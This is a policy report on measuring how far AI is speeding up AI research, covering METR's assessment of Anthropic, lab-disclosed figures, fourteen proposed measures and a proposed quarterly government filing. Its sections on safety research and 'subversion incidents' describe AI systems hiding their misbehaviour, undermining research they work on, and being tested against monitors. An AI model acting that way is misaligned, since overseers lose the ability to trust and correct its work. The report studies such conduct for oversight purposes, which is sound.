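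Some evidence suggests that the supply of chips limits research. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, the company moved work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to certain experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips.

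Computing power is also growing. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the square-root model, more chips have the same effect as more labour, so a company can move faster without more help from AI. In Kwa's example, a company's computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. Progress would be about five times as fast, but if a government asked only about the speedup due to AI, the company could truthfully answer "two".

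### Self-reports and controlled trials

The fourfold estimate comes from the people doing the work, and people have badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed before. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent.

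The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and part of the effect came from their inexperience with AI. But they also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is still relevant. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their median would fall from 4 to about 2.7, and the research speedup with the same chips from 2 to about 1.6. Nobody knows whether their error is that large, and they have much more practice with AI than the developers in the trial.

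Trials that could settle this have become much harder to run. According to Kwa, METR could not measure the later gains with another randomised trial because developers so strongly preferred to work with AI. If developers refuse to do certain tasks without AI, a trial loses the tasks for which AI probably helps most, and its result will be too low. METR's later evidence therefore comes largely from surveys, in which engineers and researchers report an average gain of around twofold. Developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that the gains are real, but it is weak evidence of their size, since the developers in 2025 also believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

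METR found related problems in another Anthropic staff survey, which the company used as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published that May, METR (2026) noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. More broadly, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking the chance that research could accelerate substantially well before AI automates all of it. For example, a survey limited to whether AI can replace a researcher would not show that a company's researchers had become three times as productive.

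### Whether models are improving faster

If research has sped up, models should eventually improve faster. In August 2026, public evidence of faster improvement was mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, as Fist and colleagues pointed out.

*When AI builds itself* also relies partly on the trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the newer rate, the length grows eightfold in a year instead of about threefold. Two months later, Fist and colleagues still gave a doubling time of roughly seven months.

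Anthropic's examples do not clearly show acceleration. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. The increase was about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of models and dates.

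The best newer evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

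METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

- The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the past year brought about two years' worth of earlier progress.
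- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

After weighing this with the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over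 the next year.

Research speedup counts only the improvement that AI causes, so a doubled rate of improvement does not by itself mean a speedup of two. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the speedup would be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This rough estimate rests on uncertain numbers, but it is close to the 1.8 derived from Kwa's model and Greenblatt's exponent. The two methods use largely different evidence, one starting from benchmark scores and the other from lines of code. Together they suggest that AI had made Anthropic's research somewhat less than twice as fast by autumn 2026, though values from about 1.2 to well above 2 are possible.

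News coverage omitted some of these distinctions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the figure applies only to well-specified tasks. As Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence involves problems with clear answers. AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to score.

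The assessment is more consistent with Epoch AI's August result than it first appears. METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, is much closer to no acceleration than its estimate for Anthropic alone. One company could be speeding up while the whole field changes little. Some benchmark gains may also be too recent or too small to distinguish from normal variation. A government that relied only on public benchmarks in August would have seen no acceleration, while METR, with access to internal data, had found probable signs of it by November.

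### Later figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic both published more internal figures in September 2026. OpenAI published first, on 6 September, announcing that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

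By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

If eight hours of an agent's time produced as much as a person's workday, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour, and the square-root model would give a speedup of about two. But an agent may produce far more than that in eight hours, or very little if it is stuck. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

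OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but also with a large increase in available computing power, so the figure is not enough to separate their effects. OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress will probably increase more slowly than these measures. It believes agents are meaningfully accelerating research but does not estimate by how much.

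Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* eleven days later. It proposes three subjects for regular disclosure and gives current figures for each: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, compared with none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. About 90 per cent of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts under close direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work.

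These shares are closer to *p* than a share of code is, because they cover research as well as programming, but *s* is still missing. Suppose they are shares of the time the work used to take. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads now took no time at all, and nothing else changed, labour would gain by a factor of only 1.35. The gain from the 90 per cent done in collaboration depends heavily on *s*. If Claude makes that work 1.2 times as fast, the gain is 1.2, and if it makes it five times as fast, the gain is 3.6. The rise from 0 to 26 per cent in six months is striking, but it shows a change in how Anthropic works and doesn't measure how fast it progresses.

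Google DeepMind appears to have published no comparable set of internal figures, although Alphabet has disclosed what share of Google's new code AI generates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that Google took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, but that is not a public series of figures either. No one can therefore compare the three companies, and even OpenAI's agent-workdays and Anthropic's share of led work measure different things.

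### Selective publication

A company that volunteers figures can choose which ones to publish, when, and how to describe them. It may benefit from making its AI look powerful. After *When AI builds itself* came out, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* noted that critics had already accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over Mythos. *When AI builds itself* also called for the option of a worldwide pause in AI development, and dramatic figures support that case. Anthropic did publish results that weakened its message, such as Claude's poor showing in the 127 cases where the human had chosen well. But readers cannot know which other measurements the company made but did not publish.

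A company can also gain from making its speedup look small. According to Kwa, Anthropic has set a threshold at AI doubling its pace of progress, so an estimate just below two has different consequences from one just above. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant gain in research speed from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

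The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic's central estimate was below two. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it, and a legislator reading it could easily have imagined a speedup of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found that they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

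Redaction also affects which evidence the public sees. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, while METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of how a company sped up its research could help rivals do the same. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

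Companies can also change their measures between publications. Anthropic's June figures mainly cover lines of code and staff estimates, while its September figures cover the share of research that Claude leads, so readers cannot combine them into one series. In September, Anthropic urged other developers to report similar measures regularly and with a public method, so that people could compare them over time and perhaps between companies.

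## Fourteen proposed measures of AI research automation

A common list of measures already existed when Anthropic asked other developers to report figures like its own. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, proposed fourteen measures for companies to track and singled out four for confidential reports to governments. Officials would learn a good deal from these four about how much research AI does and how much supervision it needs, but they would not learn how much faster research has become.

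### Three things to measure

The measures have three targets. One is the extent of automation, meaning how much AI research and engineering is actually done by AI. Benchmarks are a poor guide to this, because a model that can do a task in a test may be hard to use in a company's daily work.

Another is the pace of AI progress, including whether safety research keeps up with research on capabilities. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety technique look successful. A company could watch for a growing imbalance by comparing how much its safety and pre-training teams gain from AI.

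The last target is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. They separate this from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and tools available for oversight, because a company can have the capacity and choose not to use it.

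Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,000 code changes a week that need careful review, and staff review 800 of them, leaving a gap of 200. A year later the agents produce 5,000 such changes a week, and better tools let staff review 3,500. Staff now review more than four times as many changes, but the gap has grown to 1,500.

Automation can also narrow the gap by taking over routine work, which leaves researchers more time for checking. AI agents also keep detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential. People disagree about how much oversight is enough, so Chan and colleagues focus on whether the need for oversight is rising or falling.

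### The full list

The measures fall into four groups: experiments that test AI systems under controlled conditions, surveys of researchers about their work, operational measures that track research as it happens, and organisational measures that draw mostly on records companies already keep. The table gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each measure is to collect and how sensitive the results would be. The four measures suggested for governments are in bold.

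| Group | Measure | What it shows | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do more of the research | High | Low |
| | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests of whether monitoring catches an AI told to undermine research | Oversight capacity | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
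| | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Oversight needed | High | Low to moderate |
| | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Pace of progress, and possibly automation | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Extent of automation, and which teams gain most | High | Low |
| | **AI use in high-stakes decisions** | Extent of automation, oversight needed and achieved | Low to moderate | High |
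| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Extent of automation, oversight achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | The oversight gap | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | **Incidents in which AI subverted research** | Oversight needed | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent of automation, pace of progress, oversight capacity and achieved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
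| | **Distribution of compute** | Extent of automation | Moderate to high | High |
| | **Capital share of research spending** | Extent of automation | High | Moderate |
| | Actions that AI may take, and the approval each needs | Extent of automation, oversight needed | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The easiest measures to collect are not always the most informative. Staff surveys are easy to run, but Anthropic thought its own staff's fourfold estimate was somewhat too high. Only the count of defects tracks the oversight gap directly. To produce it, a company would take a random sample of AI-produced code and analyses, record whether and how a person reviewed each one, and track how many errors are found and when. This is hard to do well because people and AI often write a piece of work together, and errors in a scientific analysis may take years to emerge.

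### The four measures for governments

**High-stakes decisions** include launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams and releasing a model. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the approval process for such decisions. The people involved would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation they adopted almost unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they supervised it.

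A rise would suggest that AI had begun to direct research as well as carry it out, so its mistakes would do more harm and it would need closer oversight. But the figure could rise because managers started using AI to write up decisions that they still made entirely themselves. It could be too low if staff were embarrassed to admit how much they relied on AI. The survey also does not measure whether the decisions were good.

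**Subversion incidents** are cases in which an AI system tried to undermine the research it was working on, for example by hiding its own misbehaviour. The company would need monitoring that could detect them. For each one, staff would record the context, the severity, how they found it, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. More incidents would mean the research needed more oversight, even if the company had stopped every attempt.

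The count also depends on how many agents a company runs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news article on Anthropic's September figures, reports that the company's real-time monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, which works out to at least 21,000 blocked actions. Most of these may have had nothing to do with subversion. If the number of decisions doubled and the agents behaved exactly as before, the number of blocked actions would double, so officials would need a rate as well as a count.

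Better monitoring would also raise the count. The test of whether monitoring catches an AI told to undermine research can help correct for this. If a company finds ten real incidents and its monitoring catches half of the attempts in tests, the true number may be about 20. If it catches 90 per cent, the true number may be about 11. Both estimates assume that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which is doubtful.

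**Distribution of compute** is how much computing power goes to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to internal inference (such as running coding agents for staff), and to serving customers. Companies already track chip use closely to control costs, and software could label each job by purpose. If internal inference grows faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research, but if both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger.

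The share of computing used for internal inference can rise without any extra research. If a company uses 20 units for internal inference and 80 for customers, then loses half its customer traffic, the internal share of these two uses rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Companies may also classify the same work differently. One might count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as training, while another counts them as inference. According to IT之家, Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing is not a measure of the company's effort on safety.

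Internal use can also change between reports. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* notes that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between quarterly reports.

**Capital share** is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing:

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100

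Total spending includes staff, computing and other costs. Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research could make their figures easier to compare. If AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing, but computing's share can also rise for several other reasons.

### Why capital share might rise from 75 to 86 per cent

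Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on research staff, and has no other research costs. Its capital share is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. The next year it spends $6 billion on computing and the same $1 billion on staff, so its capital share rises to 6 ÷ 7, or about 86 per cent.

The company may have used the extra $3 billion to run AI agents, to pay twice as much for the same computing because chips became scarce, or to carry out a much larger training run designed and supervised by people. The capital share is the same in all three cases, but the distribution of compute differs. The table assumes that the first $3 billion bought 30 units of computing.

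| | Training | Experiments | AI agents doing research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| Second year, more automation | 15 | 12 | 33 | 60 |
| Second year, dearer chips | 15 | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| Second year, larger training run | 45 | 12 | 3 | 60 |

The company would have to report amounts of computing as well as percentages, because the split would stay at 50, 40 and 10 per cent whether chip prices doubled or the company doubled all three amounts at constant prices.

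Even the row for automation shows only that agents ran for longer, and they might have spent that time repeating failed experiments. Records of how researchers spend their time would help show whether the agents did useful work. If researchers now spend far fewer hours writing code and more hours directing and checking agents, the agents have probably taken over real work.

Automation can also leave the capital share unchanged. If the company doubled its computing budget to $6 billion and hired until staff cost $2 billion, the share would still be 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent. Chan and colleagues consider such hiring plausible because people may become more valuable as long as some essential research tasks still require human work.

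The measure also becomes insensitive at high levels. If computing costs quadrupled each year from $3 billion and staff costs stayed at $1 billion, the share would go from 75 to 92 to 98 per cent. The ratio of computing costs to staff costs, which METR suggested in 2025, would go from 3 to 12 to 48, so it would serve officials better at these levels. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about as fast as in this example. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That figure includes computing for customers, so it does not give Anthropic's capital share.

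### Reading the measures together

Chan and colleagues want people to read the measures together because each one can mislead on its own. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions could be harmless if the AI is reliable, but it is a serious warning if defects in AI-produced work are also rising.

The paper classifies none of the four measures for governments as tracking the pace of progress. The staff surveys and the yearly fall in compute needed for a given score would help measure it. Chan and colleagues rate both as less sensitive, so companies could publish them. Neither is conclusive, since staff can be wrong about their own speed, and efficiency can improve for reasons other than AI's help.

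Research speed also does not rise in proportion to the share of work automated. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 95 per cent of the original work instantly, research labour would be at most 20 times as productive. Automating the last 5 per cent would remove that limit while raising the measured share of automated work by only five percentage points. Most of the fourteen measures describe automation that has already happened. More regular reports, such as the proposed four-part quarterly filing, would shorten the reporting delay but not remove it.

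Companies also need to use the same categories before anyone can compare or add up their figures. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which Joe Kwon co-wrote after working on the list of fourteen, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0 (AI is not used) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). The idea comes from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. This task list shows which tasks nobody has measured, so that forecasters do not rely only on what is easy to count. It could still miss progress that AI systems make in ways unlike human research.

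Anthropic used the 0-to-5 scale for its September estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its model research. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If another company used the same scale but sampled different records or had people do the rating, its figure might not be comparable with Anthropic's. Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution could also introduce bias, which an outside rater could check for.

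### Industry-wide totals

Companies will hesitate to share figures that reveal their strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them as industry-wide aggregates. For example, companies might report their compute use to a trusted body, which would publish only the total for each activity. The public could then follow the trend without learning how any one company divides its compute.

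With so few companies at the frontier, a combined total may not hide much about each company's spending. Epoch AI lists the best-resourced developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta. If the total for these five were $50 billion on research computing, a company that had spent $15 billion would know that the other four had spent $35 billion. With good outside estimates for three of them, it could work out the fourth's spending.

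Industry totals can also hide a large change at a single company, which is what a government most needs to see. If five companies of equal size each use 10 per cent of their computing for internal inference and one then jumps to 50 per cent, the industry figure rises only to 18 per cent. Similarly, METR's estimate of how much faster models were improving fell when METR added other developers' models to Anthropic's.

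Officials would therefore learn much more if they received each company's figures in confidence and published only the totals than if a third party gave them only the totals. With the individual figures, they could see which company's had jumped and question that company.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure often becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or punished for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. In the example above, the company could lower its capital share from 86 to 80 per cent by moving $2 billion of its $6 billion computing bill from research to product development. A penalty for each subversion incident would be worse, because the easiest way to reduce the count is to look less carefully for incidents.

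Companies can also meet a target honestly and still defeat its purpose. If a rule had counted only Astra experiments, the count would have fallen sharply in August, when OpenAI restricted that model and its researchers switched most of the freed chips to other models.

Some researchers already want to set targets for how AI companies divide their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular, audited reports on compute use as a first step towards deliberately slowing AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would then shift compute to other uses, in one example cutting capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's total. They argue that such a limit would give companies a reason to cheat, which would make their basic reporting method unreliable, but that stronger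 auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

A company facing such a limit would want to relabel its capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work to one that misses real capabilities research. This makes sense for a limit, but it would overstate the amount of capabilities research in a report meant only to inform. A government that wanted both a limit and accurate reports would probably need two sets of categories.

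Setting the limit is difficult too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that measures like these don't show at what value anyone should act. It cites a survey in which one AI researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the underlying danger. For example, a rule might forbid AI from leading more than half of a company's research, but a company at 40 per cent whose staff no longer understood the results could be in more danger than one at 60 per cent.

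None of the fourteen measures directly tests that understanding, although it is half of the paper's definition of oversight. Bodkin and colleagues have some evidence that this understanding is at risk. They found that the code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

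The proposed alternative is an oral examination. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, call in the people responsible at short notice, and ask them to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone could. Auditors could examine a random sample of projects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

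This test gives officials a clear point at which to act, unlike a capital share of 86 per cent. Staff could still cram for it, and a team that understood its work perfectly could still be accelerating research at a dangerous pace. The grading rules are also untested. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial at one company, with at least 22 audits and no power to stop work.

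## A proposed quarterly filing on AI research automation

Governments will learn little from measures of research automation unless a law specifies who must report them, when and to whom. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, proposed such a law in August 2026 as part of a blueprint for federal AI rules. Frontier developers would send the government a confidential quarterly report on the automation of their research, and another report within four business days of a material change. The same month, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that companies publish this information voluntarily instead. It would limit new legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave.

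ARI was still promoting a disclosure plan in the autumn. On 26 October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an ARI framework that would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. This description fits the August blueprint but would also fit a newer, more detailed text, so it does not establish that ARI has changed its terms.

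### Who would file, and why

A developer would have to file if it has started training a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, one run of that size costs about $70 million, so nearly every company that meets the first threshold will also meet the second. ARI expects the law to cover only a handful of companies.

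The filing is one of three parts of the blueprint. In the other two, the government sets minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and sends examiners to check them. Automated AI research is one of five risks that every framework must address, along with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and model autonomy, but it is the only one with its own regular filing. ARI gives three reasons:

- Faster research brings forward dangers in every other area, and could outrun the cycle in which the regulator updates its standards.
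- Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so a reporting system is easier to set up now than later.
- Nobody knows whether automation will lead to runaway acceleration or to a stall. The evidence sits inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

The third reason should appeal to people who expect slow progress as much as to those who expect an explosion.

### What the report would contain

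ARI borrowed the schedule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Listed companies file a full report each year (Form 10-K), a shorter one each quarter (Form 10-Q), and a notice soon after certain events (Form 8-K), which since 2023 have included material cybersecurity incidents. Many large private companies do not have to file. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) blames changes that Congress made in 2012 and argues for reversing them. ARI's filing would avoid this gap because its tests for who must file do not depend on how a company raises money.

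Each quarterly report would have four categories. They describe broad functions of AI research so that they still apply if companies change how they build AI. Congress would write the categories into law and leave the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines to the regulator. The blueprint names only one of the categories, "safety, evaluation, and oversight".

The main figures must be auditable. ARI's example is the share of computing in each category that goes to AI working autonomously, which an examiner could compare with the company's own records of chip use. Figures that a company can only estimate, such as researcher hours replaced by AI, would supplement these. Putting estimates second makes sense, since developers in METR's early trial overestimated AI's effect on their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. But the auditable figures mostly measure effort rather than results,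 so the less reliable estimates come closer to measuring research speedup.

A company would also have to report whether its human review passes a fixed test. The conditions include:

- people can step in before AI's work enters the wider research process, and do so;
- the amount and speed of that work leave a supervisor time to assess each distinct action;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
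- the review rules keep important decisions under human control.

Next to its answers, the company would give the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

The government would hold the reports under security controls that match their sensitivity, and exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would protect trade secrets. The public would get summaries for the safety category and a yearly report that combines data from all companies. The government could penalise a developer for knowingly making a false statement or failing to keep the underlying records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for an error that the developer finds and corrects in good faith.

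### An invented filing

In this example, a developer with 1,000 researchers files its report for the first quarter of 2027 on 30 April. All the numbers and the first three categories are invented.

| Category | Share of computing used by autonomous AI, previous quarter | This quarter | Autonomous outputs | Share a person examined | Company's estimate of researcher hours replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
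| Engineering | 40% | 48% | 200,000 | 22% | 250,000 |
| Experiments | 25% | 35% | 40,000 | 15% | 110,000 |
| Research direction | 2% | 3% | 500 | 100% | 5,000 |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 30% | 33% | 20,000 | 40% | 35,000 |

Officials would learn that automation is growing fastest in experiments, and that people still decide what to research. They could also make a rough estimate of the research speedup, although ARI does not explicitly require one:

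1. The 1,000 researchers work about 480,000 hours in a quarter.
2. By the company's estimate, AI adds the equivalent of 400,000 hours, so research labour is 880,000 ÷ 480,000, or 1.8 times what it would be without AI.
3. If progress grows with the square root of labour and the supply of chips is fixed, research is about 1.35 times as fast.

The speedup estimate depends on the least reliable column, and officials could not calculate it from the auditable columns alone. If AI actually added only 200,000 hours, the speedup would be about 1.2.

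Suppose the company also states that it passes the oversight test. People reviewed 44,000 of the 200,000 engineering outputs. If that took 11,000 hours, each review averaged 15 minutes, and reviewing every output at that pace would take 50,000 hours. On a literal reading, the company fails the second condition, because its supervisors do not have time to assess each distinct action.

Other large developers would probably fail it too. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Checking a billion decisions at one second each would take about 278,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 1,700 people. The regulator would have to decide whether a "distinct action" is a single command, a finished code change or a whole experiment, and the same company could pass or fail depending on the choice.

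### A change that would trigger an early report

On Monday 10 May, the same developer lets its agents start small training runs without human approval. On Thursday 13 May, it finds in a routine check that autonomous AI now uses 60 per cent of the computing power for experiments, up from 35 per cent, and that people examine 6 per cent of the results, down from 15 per cent. If this is a material change, the developer must report the new figures. It must also report any response that its safety framework now requires, such as a daily human review of the runs agents start.

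The deadline depends on when the four business days begin. The main text of ARI's blueprint counts from the discovery of the change, which makes the report due on Wednesday 19 May. Its summary of the filings counts from the change itself, which makes the report due on Friday 14 May, one day after the company noticed the change. The SEC's rule for cyber incidents counts from the company's decision that an incident is material. On that basis, if a committee decided on Monday 24 May that the change was material, the report would be due on 28 May. Even the latest of these dates is two months before the next quarterly report, assuming it is due on 30 July.

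### When a change is "material"

ARI does not define "material". In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts have applied this test for decades, but companies still apply it unevenly to AI. About 60 per cent of S&P 500 companies view AI as a material risk, but only 40 per cent disclose anything related to it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, saw no need for new rules because existing ones already require companies to report material information about AI.

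Others want the SEC to explain the term. Strauss and colleagues propose official guidance and a separate 8-K item for AI incidents. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* suggests a plain-English definition that would include systemic model failures and major outages. These ideas do not transfer well to research automation, where the important change may be a success, such as a sudden acceleration that might please investors but should worry a safety regulator.

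The regulator could use a numerical rule instead. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of several such rules. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, in August 2026 AI did 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If the share rose steadily, by five percentage points a month, the rules would have worked as follows.

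| Trigger | Early reports from Anthropic, March to August | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rise of 10 points in one month | None | A steady rise never triggers it |
| A rise of 10 points since the last report | Two, at 11 and 21 per cent | Misses a rise from 92 to 100 per cent |
| A doubling since the last report | Four, at 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent | Three reports come in the first six weeks, and none can come once the share passes 50 per cent |
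| A halving of the share that people lead | None | Nothing happens until AI leads about half the work |

Only the last rule becomes more sensitive as full automation approaches, when a rise of a few percentage points could remove the remaining human bottleneck. It would work best with the second rule, which covers the earlier stages.

A trigger based on research speedup would be more direct but harder to apply. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have said exactly when the figure passed two.

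Form 8-K avoids some of this difficulty by listing specific events, and an AI regulator could do the same. The list might include giving agents permission to start training runs, crossing a threshold that the company's own framework sets for automated research, and halving the share of AI's work that people examine. A company can date each of these from its records. The regulator would still need a general clause for unforeseen changes. It would also have to update the list often, which is a good reason to leave the list out of the statute.

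### The case for voluntary publication

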